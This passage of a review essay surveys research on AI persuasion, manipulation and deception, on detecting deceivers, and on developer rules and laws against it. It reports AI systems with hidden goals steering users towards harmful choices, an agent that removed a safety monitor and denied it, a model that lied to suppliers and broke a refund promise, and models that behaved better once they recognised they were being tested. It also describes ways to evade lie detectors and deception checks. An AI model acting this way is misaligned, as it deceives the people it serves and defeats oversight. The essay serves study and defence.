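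The best-known evidence on the other side has recently become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. GPT-4 without the information did not differ significantly from human opponents, and human opponents gained nothing from having it.

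Measuring what the information added, however, requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The paper first reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) replaced the result in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected odds were 49% higher with personal information, but the margin of error runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personalisation and with none. It was also far smaller than the British experiments, which could detect effects of less than a point.

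Studies of written messages disagree too. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader persuaded no better than generic ones, however many personal attributes it used. Matz and colleagues, whose work Akbulut and colleagues review, found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile persuaded better than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that tailored ones beat generic ones in its second study but not its first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

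*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, argues that it is better to ask which kind of personalisation works, and by how much, than whether it works at all, because a persuader who knows the listener has every option that an uninformed one has, and some more. This holds for an ideal persuader, who would ignore useless information, but a real one can do worse by acting on a poor model of its audience, as the badly matched donation appeals show.

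These experiments also test something narrower than theory of mind. A model can learn little about a person's beliefs from her age and party affiliation, and even less about what she would infer from a particular remark. Models given no personal information could still learn about participants from what they typed in conversation. In the British experiments, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from one. Some of that gain may have come from answering participants' objections, though the models could also present more facts in a conversation.

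Personal data therefore adds little to political persuasion by the models tested so far, which mostly date from 2025 or earlier. It is not yet known whether a system that tracked a listener's beliefs well would gain more. Moore and colleagues' game with o3 suggests that it might, but the gain in that game came against a program rather than a person.

Machines could also use models of people's minds to decide whom to approach, which average effects could miss. Every participant in these experiments got a persuasive message, whereas the chatbot therapist in Williams and colleagues' study singled out the few users who would welcome harmful encouragement.

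### Persuasion that hides its aim

People who know that a chatbot is meant to change their minds can discount what it says. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people don't know. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

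At the end of the study, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view. The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument. The 1-point shift was not distinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

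Much of the difference comes from how rarely the subject came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. But even among people whose chatbot did make its case, the estimated shift was about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation, so rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. The covert argument was also weaker because it was made in passing, with a median of 54 words on the subject against 212 in the open conversation.

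Timing somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while most of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

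The covert attempt failed even though the chatbot knew which side each user was on. The researchers had also asked people who already used AI to bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

The covert chatbot hid that it was arguing for one side, though it was not necessarily deceiving anyone about basic income, since its arguments could be sound. On Akbulut and colleagues' account, hiding this rules out rational persuasion, because users cannot allow for an aim they don't know about. The open conversation was ordinary persuasion, and it was far more effective. A political campaign would therefore have little reason to prefer secrecy, though a company that controlled a very popular chatbot might settle for small effects in a close election.

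Akbulut and colleagues ran nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulative tactics, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of favouring one fund, while others read cards that favoured one. The remaining studies used the same design for public policy and health supplements.

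The researchers instructed one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They gave the other version the same goal but instructed it not to deceive people or invent information. They counted tactics in the policy discussions, where the first version used at least one in 30.3% of its replies. The second did so in 8.8%, so the goal was enough to produce some manipulation without instructions to use these tactics.

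More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. Both versions usually outperformed the cards on finance and policy, but did not differ from each other in most comparisons. Among the exceptions, the version with the tactics reversed the supplement preferences of more people. In the policy discussions, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more.

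Since both versions also used ordinary arguments, the studies do not show how much of the influence came from manipulation. If tripling the rate of manipulative replies made little difference, most of the influence probably came from ordinary persuasion. Participants who heard the manipulative tactics suffered the process harm even where the tactics had no effect.

### Asking for advice

A user who asks for advice has already raised the subject, which is otherwise a covert persuader's main difficulty. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people imagine choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that might not exist and one with a subscription that would eventually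 cost more than the buyer's budget.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. The first assistant was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and the third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Money: switched to a harmful option | Money: switched to the best option | Emotions: switched to a harmful option | Emotions: switched to the best option |
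|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant. The gap remains large either way.)

The tactics again had no clear added effect, and they may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In the comments on financial choices, 29% of the people who had talked to the third assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the second. Most people still found both assistants helpful.

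This is the clearest case of manipulation among these experiments. The assistants with hidden goals deceived users about their role by presenting themselves as advisers while working against the people they advised. They used distraction and flattering or pleasant talk much more often than invented facts, which appeared in only 3.9% of the third assistant's replies about money.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues does not isolate the effect of mind-modelling. The researchers told both manipulative assistants to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions and to consider the weak points of the user's personality, but they also gave both a hidden goal. The third assistant had neither the instruction nor the goal, though all three had the participant's personality scores. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed an assistant with the hidden goal and no instruction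 to model the user.

The choices were also imaginary, and the products had no brand names or reputations to look up. Real buyers spending their own money would probably resist more. Even so, these results and the basic-income experiment together suggest that a hidden aim is more dangerous in a trusted adviser than in a chatbot that has to work politics into a conversation about something else.

### Relying on a companion

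An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. People may follow its advice or keep talking to it because they feel attached to it, so it can influence them without convincing them by argument.

Attachment need not reduce autonomy. People reasonably rely on friends, and users of the companion app Replika have described feeling close to it and emotionally safe. Dependence becomes a problem when people keep doing something they would not choose on reflection. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, which she compares to addiction. People became most attached to systems that sought a relationship only moderately.

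A separate question is whether people become more attached to a companion that has more information about them. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group the model had access to earlier conversations, in another it had a profile from a long questionnaire, and in a third it had only the current conversation.

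Each day, people felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation did not make these changes larger, or make people more likely to accept bad suggestions in a final task. There was slight evidence that people who had used the model with a memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster, which would give such a model more information to use if it later had a reason to deceive them.

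Over the week, users of the model with a memory and the model with no information became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but users of the model with a profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This explanation is a guess. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot establish that the conversations caused the decline. Discussing assigned topics for five days is also very different from using a companion one has chosen for a year.

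If the fall in social contact is real, it matters for more than loneliness, because a person who stops discussing her decisions with friends loses the people most likely to notice that her adviser has an interest in what she decides.

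## Can the target detect or deter a deceiver that models it better?

Someone who no longer discusses her decisions with friends has to notice for herself when an adviser is working against her. She can try to work out what the adviser wants her to believe and why, which requires a theory of mind as good as the adviser's. Or she can notice that something is wrong without knowing what, like a buyer who walks away from a car because it is strangely cheap. Researchers have built software that takes each approach.

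### Matching the deceiver's theory of mind

To understand a deceiver's plan, a target has to think about what the deceiver wants her to believe, as in "he wants me to think the brakes are fine". In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small language model to do this using Avalon, a party game of hidden loyalties.

In their version, three Good players and two Evil ones go on quests in small teams. The Evil players know which side everyone is on, while each Good player knows only their own. Every team member secretly plays a pass or a fail card, and one fail card is enough to make the quest fail. The players then discuss what happened.

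The AVCORP collection contains 5,000 statements from 250 such games, in which language models wrote the dialogue. Of these, 4,000 are labelled with one of 37 tactics, such as "truthful misdirection", giving accurate details that distract from the relevant truth. The other 1,000 come from one Good player in each game, the Investigator, and are accompanied by a record of its reasoning. After each round, the Investigator explains every other player's behaviour twice, once assuming the player is Good and once assuming the player is Evil. It then rates how suspicious each player is and states what that player believes. For strong suspects only, it goes one order deeper and asks what they are trying to make others believe.

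This reasoning had identified both Evil players by the end of 233 of the 250 games. The quest results alone would have identified them in only 12, so most of the evidence came from what the players said.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. They tested it on the other 25 and on 20 games between people. They counted a game as solved if a model named both Evil players and nobody else.

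| Model | AVCORP games solved (of 25) | Human games solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for reasoning | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for reasoning and tactics | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | Not tested |

The small model had an advantage over the large ones because it was trained on games from the same source as the test. In the human games, training made it better at identifying suspects in each round, but its final verdicts were better or worse than the untrained model's depending on the prompt. The results also don't show that reasoning about nested beliefs caused the improvement, since every trained version learned it along with everything else.

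Nobody has tested the trained model outside Avalon, and there is reason to expect it to do worse elsewhere. In the game, the Investigator can rely on exactly two of the other four players being deceivers with a known goal, but a car buyer doesn't know whether the seller is deceiving her. Suppose one seller in 20 is dishonest, and a detector judges both honest and dishonest sellers correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 sellers, it would catch 45 of the 50 dishonest ones but also accuse 95 honest ones, so about two in three accusations would be false.

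In Sarkadi's arms-race simulations, investigators dominated deceivers only while their theory of mind stayed one order higher than the deceivers'.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Alon and colleagues designed a defence against a deceiver that models its target better than the target models it. In their repeated ultimatum game, a depth-1 sender fooled a depth-0 receiver by posing as a random sender, and the receiver earned less than it expected. Their defence, the ℵ-mechanism (aleph-mechanism), uses the gap between expected and actual earnings in four steps.

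1. **Check the behaviour.** For each kind of sender it knows, the receiver simulates 200 series of offers and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones. If the real offers shrink much more or much less than the simulated ones, they probably came from some other kind of sender.
2. **Check the rewards.** The receiver also compares its total earnings with what it would have earned in the simulations. For example, a receiver that accepts everything from a random sender should have about 3 units after six rounds. A random sender would leave it with 1.2 or less only about once in 100 games.
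3. **Rule out suspects.** A kind of sender that fails either check stays ruled out for the rest of the game. Once none is left, the receiver concludes that it is facing something it has no model of.
4. **Retaliate.** The receiver refuses every remaining offer, so neither side earns anything more. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

Much of the deterrence comes from the threat of refusal, which works because a depth-1 sender can simulate the receiver. The same ability that lets the sender deceive the receiver also lets it foresee refusals and try not to provoke them.

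In the simulations, the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's earnings up. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A sender with a perfect disguise would pass both checks, but it would have to be as generous as a random sender and so give up most of the gain from deceiving.

Alon and colleagues also tried a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who bluffed met an opponent who reasoned deeply enough to see through the bluff and take 2 units a round. Because the players learned their earnings only at the end, the bluffer had to rely on the behaviour check. When the opponent's moves fitted no type the bluffer knew, the bluffer switched to the move whose worst outcome was least bad (the minimax strategy). In this game that was also the honest move, and both players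 then earned nothing.

The defence also produces false alarms. When the sender really was random, the receiver wrongly cut it off in just under half of games at the most tolerant settings and in nearly all games at the strictest. Even tolerant settings lowered the receiver's average earnings from 0.5 units a round to about 0.4. An honest partner who behaves erratically could be cut off in the same way. Alon and colleagues suggest that such an oversensitive alarm might help explain paranoia without assuming that paranoid people reason too much about other minds.

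Retaliation also hurts the receiver. A deceived receiver without the defence earned about 0.1 units a round. The defence's best settings doubled this against a sender that insisted on keeping at least a tenth of the money. Against a sender that insisted on half, the receiver earned less than 0.1 at all but the most tolerant settings, because it soon stopped accepting anything. The sender also lost heavily, which makes the threat credible.

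Finally, deceivers adapt to the checks used against them. The simulated sender knew how the checks worked, so it stayed just inside their limits for as long as that benefited it. Alon and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. They also mention the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who is generous until the very end. The reward check might flag her early because it reacts to unusually high earnings as well as unusually low ones, while a version that reacted only to low earnings would miss her until it was too late.

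Most people who buy a car have no series of past rewards to examine, and bad brakes may not show up for months. The threat is also weak if the deceiver has little to lose. A program that sends fraudulent offers to thousands of strangers will not change its behaviour because one of them stops replying. The defence is better suited to long relationships, such as a company's dealings with a supplier or a user's with an assistant whose developer wants to keep her as a customer. Alon and colleagues propose applying it to language models by comparing a model's output with the output expected in that context, and blocking people who use the model to manipulate others. They have not tested this, and it would first require a definition of typical behaviour for a system that can talk about anything.

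### Can people tell when an AI is lying?

People do little better than chance at spotting other people's lies. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do better with machines. Visitors to an Italian science festival could ask each of two chatbots four questions about an incident, such as a stolen password, before deciding which one to shut off. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to tell the truth and the other was free to lie.

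Players picked the deceiver in 56.6% of 415 games, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Asking more questions did not reliably help, and neither did putting the same question to both chatbots. Players who accused a chatbot directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds or because the accusation prompted a convincing denial. Questions about details of the case didn't help either. Both chatbots knew the details, and the players had no outside source to check the answers against.

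The deceiver did write differently from the honest chatbot. It asked three times as many questions back and hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the honest chatbot. A simple statistical model that used cues like these identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time. But the statistical model had learned the cues from other games with the same chatbots, and a different chatbot, or one instructed to sound direct, might not show them.

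Some evidence suggests that AI lies are harder to spot than human ones. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a language model read transcripts of Mafia, another game of hidden roles, and tried to identify the liars. It beat chance with both human and AI players but did worse with the AI players. They also wrote more, which may have made their transcripts harder to follow. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an older experiment by Spitale and colleagues, in which people recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 rather than a person had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92). GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

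### Do warnings and AI advisers help?

If people can't spot deception unaided, software could monitor the conversation and warn them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording and named the incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

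Everyone in that experiment had a manipulative adviser, so a general increase in suspicion would have looked like success. Researchers would have to include honest advisers and some false alarms to test whether the warnings also make people reject good advice. In everyday use, the software would also have to infer the incentives of a chatbot whose developer might want to hide them.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of delivering a warning. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by favouring a brand. People without help followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for people who were warned when the steering happened. Neither a briefing in advance nor a timely warning that also required a written response made a significant difference,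 but with only about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The successful warnings did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged one that was meant to steer them. Flattery and excessive agreement were flagged least often, in 4% of instances, and people followed the chatbot most often (77%) when it used them. A warning can evidently make people hesitate over a recommendation without helping them recognise how the chatbot is influencing them.

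General labels seem much less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that telling people they were talking to an AI changed neither their opinion of a flattering chatbot nor its influence on them. Longer labels that described the flattery and its effects changed their opinion but did not reliably reduce the influence. One suggested reason is that labels appeal to deliberate judgement, while flattery works by making people feel understood. Unlike the DISARM warnings, the labels also did not identify a particular message or whose interests it served.

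Another option is an AI adviser that judges whether a statement is true. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite a meta-analysis in which 3,653 models that detect human lies in text averaged 74.4% accuracy. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that such software can outperform people, but rarely by enough for researchers to give up on human judgement.

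However, people don't make good use of these verdicts. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector. People followed a detector that was right 89% of the time more than one that was right 54% of the time. But they departed further from more confident verdicts, especially those that called the statement a lie. Their final judgements were no more accurate than the detector's, and sometimes less. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence, and suggest that people also believe others by default and dislike calling someone a liar. People may feel less awkward about accusing a chatbot, but this experiment did not test that.

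A mechanic's inspection avoids many of these problems, because even a seller who models the buyer perfectly can't change what the mechanic finds. But outside checks work only for claims that someone else can verify, which excludes most of what a companion chatbot says about its feelings or motives.

### Could the defence become the danger?

A machine that can work out what a deceiver wants its target to believe has most of what it needs to deceive. In the game with the bluffer, the deeper player used its understanding of the bluff to take 2 units a round, as well as to protect itself, until the bluffer's defence stopped it.

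Saad and colleagues argue that AVCORP adds no new ability to deceive, because its tactics come from published theories and its reasoning is always the Investigator's. They released the deceptive statements so that researchers can check what a detector needs to recognise, but they concede that a model could learn to imitate them. This risk seems modest, because language models wrote the statements.

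Lie detectors may be more useful to deceivers than to their targets. Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, reword statements to fool a lie detector. They had up to ten attempts and were told the detector's verdict after each. The model got about nine in ten lies past the detector, while people managed about half. People also made true statements look like lies about half the time, which the model hardly ever did. The researchers think the model made general changes that signal truthfulness, while people deliberately used signs of lying. The model therefore probably succeeded without a detailed understanding of how lies sound. Anyone who can use a detector repeatedly can practise against it, but restricting outside access makes it harder for independent researchers to test.

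The ℵ-mechanism offers less opportunity for misuse because it needs no model of the deceiver's mind. A monitor that reads a user's conversations is riskier because it has access to everything she tells her chatbot, including her worries and which warnings she ignores. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model for their monitor partly so that it could eventually run on the user's own computer, without sending her conversations to a second company.

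## What are developers and lawmakers doing about it?

Developers and lawmakers can act before a deceptive system starts talking to a user, whereas a monitor that reads her conversations can warn her only afterward. Chen and colleagues trace AI deception to three conditions: the system gains from a false belief, it can create one, and the circumstances let it, for example because nobody is supervising. Responses can therefore target the motive, the ability or the opportunity. To compare them, suppose a dealer gives Donald's job to a chatbot, which has to sell Ivan the BMW with the failing brakes.

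### Can developers leave out the dangerous abilities?

Developers would lose too much by removing theory of mind from machines altogether. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, in which a speaker means something by a remark only if she intends her listener to respond in some way and to recognise that intention. On this account, a machine that could not think about how others see its intentions could not fully communicate, honestly or otherwise.

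A more selective idea is to favour skills that help cooperation more than deception. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, divide cooperative skills into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions, and acknowledge that these skills can also help a system coerce people. Predicting what a buyer will conclude from a remark helps honest and dishonest sellers about equally, but being able to make commitments helps honest sellers more. For example, the chatbot could be given the power to bind the dealer to refund Ivan if a mechanic finds bad brakes within a week. That promise would cost an honest dealer almost nothing and would remove most of the profit from lying.

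A dishonest dealer would not offer the refund, though Ivan could learn something from the missing offer. The larger problem is that developers are late in choosing which skills to give machines. GPT-5 can already arrange events so that a character ends up with a false belief. A developer who holds back a skill also does not stop others from building it.

Developers can also let a system model people but restrict how it uses what it infers. OpenAI added rules of this kind in October 2026 to its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), a model must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and must not make unfounded claims about what it has stored or forgotten. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse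 now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether he means this as an exception, because placing the order would ignore his earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight.

That user can correct the model's picture of him. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the model should, where possible, work what it knows about a user into its answers silently or naturally, so users won't see many of its inferences. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues read an open model's internal guesses about a user's age, gender, education and social class, showed them next to the chat and let the user change them.

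Neither measure would help Ivan much. A reckless deceiver needs only modest confidence in its model of the buyer, and the chatbot can have more than that without any personal data, because nearly every buyer wants a safe car. A dashboard showing Ivan's age and education would not reveal the belief the lie relies on. Limits on user modelling would help more against a system that picks out unusual people, as the chatbot therapist did.

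### Can training remove the motive?

Telling a model to be accurate reduces deception, but whoever controls the instructions can change them. Training aims at something more durable.

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues turned their definition of deception into a training method called path-specific objectives, which gives an agent no credit for effects it achieves by influencing the target's decision. In their war game, a weak army defends only because this keeps the enemy from attacking. If training treats the enemy's decision as fixed, defending loses its advantage and the army learns to retreat, which reveals its weakness. They also used their approach to reduce deception by language models whose goal was to have an evaluator judge them truthful.

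*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) compared this method with "shielding", in which a program checks the agent's plan and replaces it with a safe one if it is deceptive. A plan fails the check if, in any situation that can arise in the game, it meets Ward and colleagues' definition of deception: the agent intends the target's decision, and the target believes a false claim that the agent does not believe.

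In the first of two small games, path-specific objectives and shielding both stopped the deception, and the agent reached the best score an honest agent could get. In the second, the agent could gain only by influencing the target. Path-specific objectives therefore left it with nothing to learn from, while the shielded agent again reached the best honest score.

Selling a car resembles the second game, since a seller earns money only by influencing a buyer. Path-specific objectives would remove the chatbot's reason to lie about the BMW, but also its reason to describe any car well. A shield would block "it's safe" if it could establish what the chatbot believes about the brakes. If it tested only the chatbot's sentences, though, it would let through the remark that the car passed its inspection in March, because that is true. To catch the palter, it would have to test what Ivan concludes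 from the remark, that the brakes work today. In a small game the researchers can list every claim and situation in advance, but nobody can do that for a conversation.

Developers now rely more on training models to reason about written rules. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to consider rules against covert action, such as hiding or distorting information that mattered to the task, before they acted. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The models may therefore be less honest with real users than they were in the tests.

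Another method tries to expose what the model did without removing its motive. Briefly's *OpenAI is training models to 'confess' when they lie* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second one about whether its methods were legitimate. The model is rewarded for an honest confession, and admitting a fault does not reduce its reward for the main answer. In OpenAI's tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

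In the car sale, the chatbot would confess to the dealer who runs it. He profits from misleading Ivan, so he would take the confession only as a sign that the chatbot is working. Confessions protect buyers if they reach someone with an interest in honesty, such as the model's developer or a regulator.

Chen and colleagues are pessimistic about all such training. They argue that it can teach models to look honest instead of being honest, and that each countermeasure favours whatever deception it fails to catch. For example, after Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking assistant's first trick, it found a new one. Chen and colleagues go further, claiming that deception cannot be removed without damaging a model's core intelligence. The 2025 results do not settle that claim, but they show that training can make covert behaviour much rarer, at least under test conditions.

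### What do Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models?

Both companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains how its model Claude should behave and why. Anthropic tells Claude it should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rule covers white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates with true statements or selective framing. It therefore applies to both the lie about the BMW and the remark about the March inspection.

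Part of Anthropic's reasoning, quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them. In the same passage, Anthropic offers a test for manipulation: Claude should be suspicious of any attempt to influence someone that it would not be comfortable telling that person about. The seller who frightens a buyer about driving her children home would fail this test, because the tactic works less well once she knows about it.

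*Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes Anthropic's guidance that Claude, when comforting someone who is grieving, may choose what to emphasise and frame it with compassion, but may not deceive. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to placate someone with deliberately vague answers. A robot that followed these rules could ask Maria to talk about her dead husband, but could not tell her that he would be home soon.

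OpenAI has similar rules with different limits. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits a model from steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI counts a correct answer in kilometres as misleading if the model doesn't mention the restriction.

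The same edition contained an exception for secrets. If a developer has given the model confidential instructions and a user asks whether they contain a certain word, the model should decline to answer, because a false "no" would be a lie. But if even a refusal would reveal the secret, OpenAI permitted a lie as a last resort. Anthropic also lets Claude keep its instructions confidential, but does not let it deny having any.

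The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec makes honesty and transparency one of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, finds them similar in practice. According to 日本時事新聞, one important addition is that a model may not hide or falsify relevant information to escape monitoring or correction by the people who supervise it. OpenAI gives this principle its highest rank, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the general rule against lying ranked lower in the February 2025 edition, where a user could set it aside, for example to play a bluffing game.

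In the car sale, both companies' rules would forbid the chatbot to call the BMW safe, but they could differ on the inspection remark. Anthropic's rule covers the remark regardless of who benefits. OpenAI's 2025 rule on steering concerned the model's own agenda, and the agenda here is the dealer's, so under OpenAI's rules the answer would depend on whether leaving out the fact about the brakes counts as a misleading omission. Anthropic's wording also protects people on the other side of a deal. An agent buying a car for its owner could refuse to reveal her price limit, but could not state a false one.

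Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It adds that a week before the new edition appeared, the company said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs may not always match its constitution. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it, and falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. This is similar to the car dealer's case, because the operator asked for profit and the model came up with the lies itself.

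Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare them with what the models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests for this. None of these measures restrains a dealer who runs an open model on his own computer and trains it to sell.

### Keeping a deceptive model away from people

If training fails, a developer can withhold the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

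The decision shows that evidence of deception can stop a commercial release. But it depended on OpenAI's own tests and standards, and a competitor under more financial pressure might have released a similar model. The dealer would have one fewer product to choose from, though he could still buy a smaller relative of the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released that October.

Park and colleagues want regulators to require thorough risk assessments for any system capable of deception, rather than leave them to each company's discretion. As of 2026, nearly every advanced model is capable of deception, so assessors would have to concentrate on how often a model deceives and what it could achieve by doing so. Chen and colleagues suggest narrower restrictions on use, such as giving a system only the tools its task requires and adding a check before any high-risk action. For example,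 a rule that the chatbot cannot complete a sale until someone attaches a current brake inspection would protect Ivan even if the chatbot lied to him throughout, but only a dealer willing to lose the sale would adopt it voluntarily.

### What does the law forbid?

Several laws in force in December 2026 could apply to the dealer's chatbot, although lawmakers wrote most of them without considering theory of mind.

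| Law | In force since | Does a case require proof of intent? | Would it cover the lie about the BMW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques | February 2025 | Not of an intent to cause harm | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose a chatbot | August 2026 | No | No, only a failure to disclose |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Yes | Only if the chatbot also hides what it is |
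| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | No | Probably not, since it exempts customer service |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | No | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, ban on deceptive practices | 1938 | No | Yes |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing deception by machines as such. Article 5 bans selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following hold:

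1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The distortion leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

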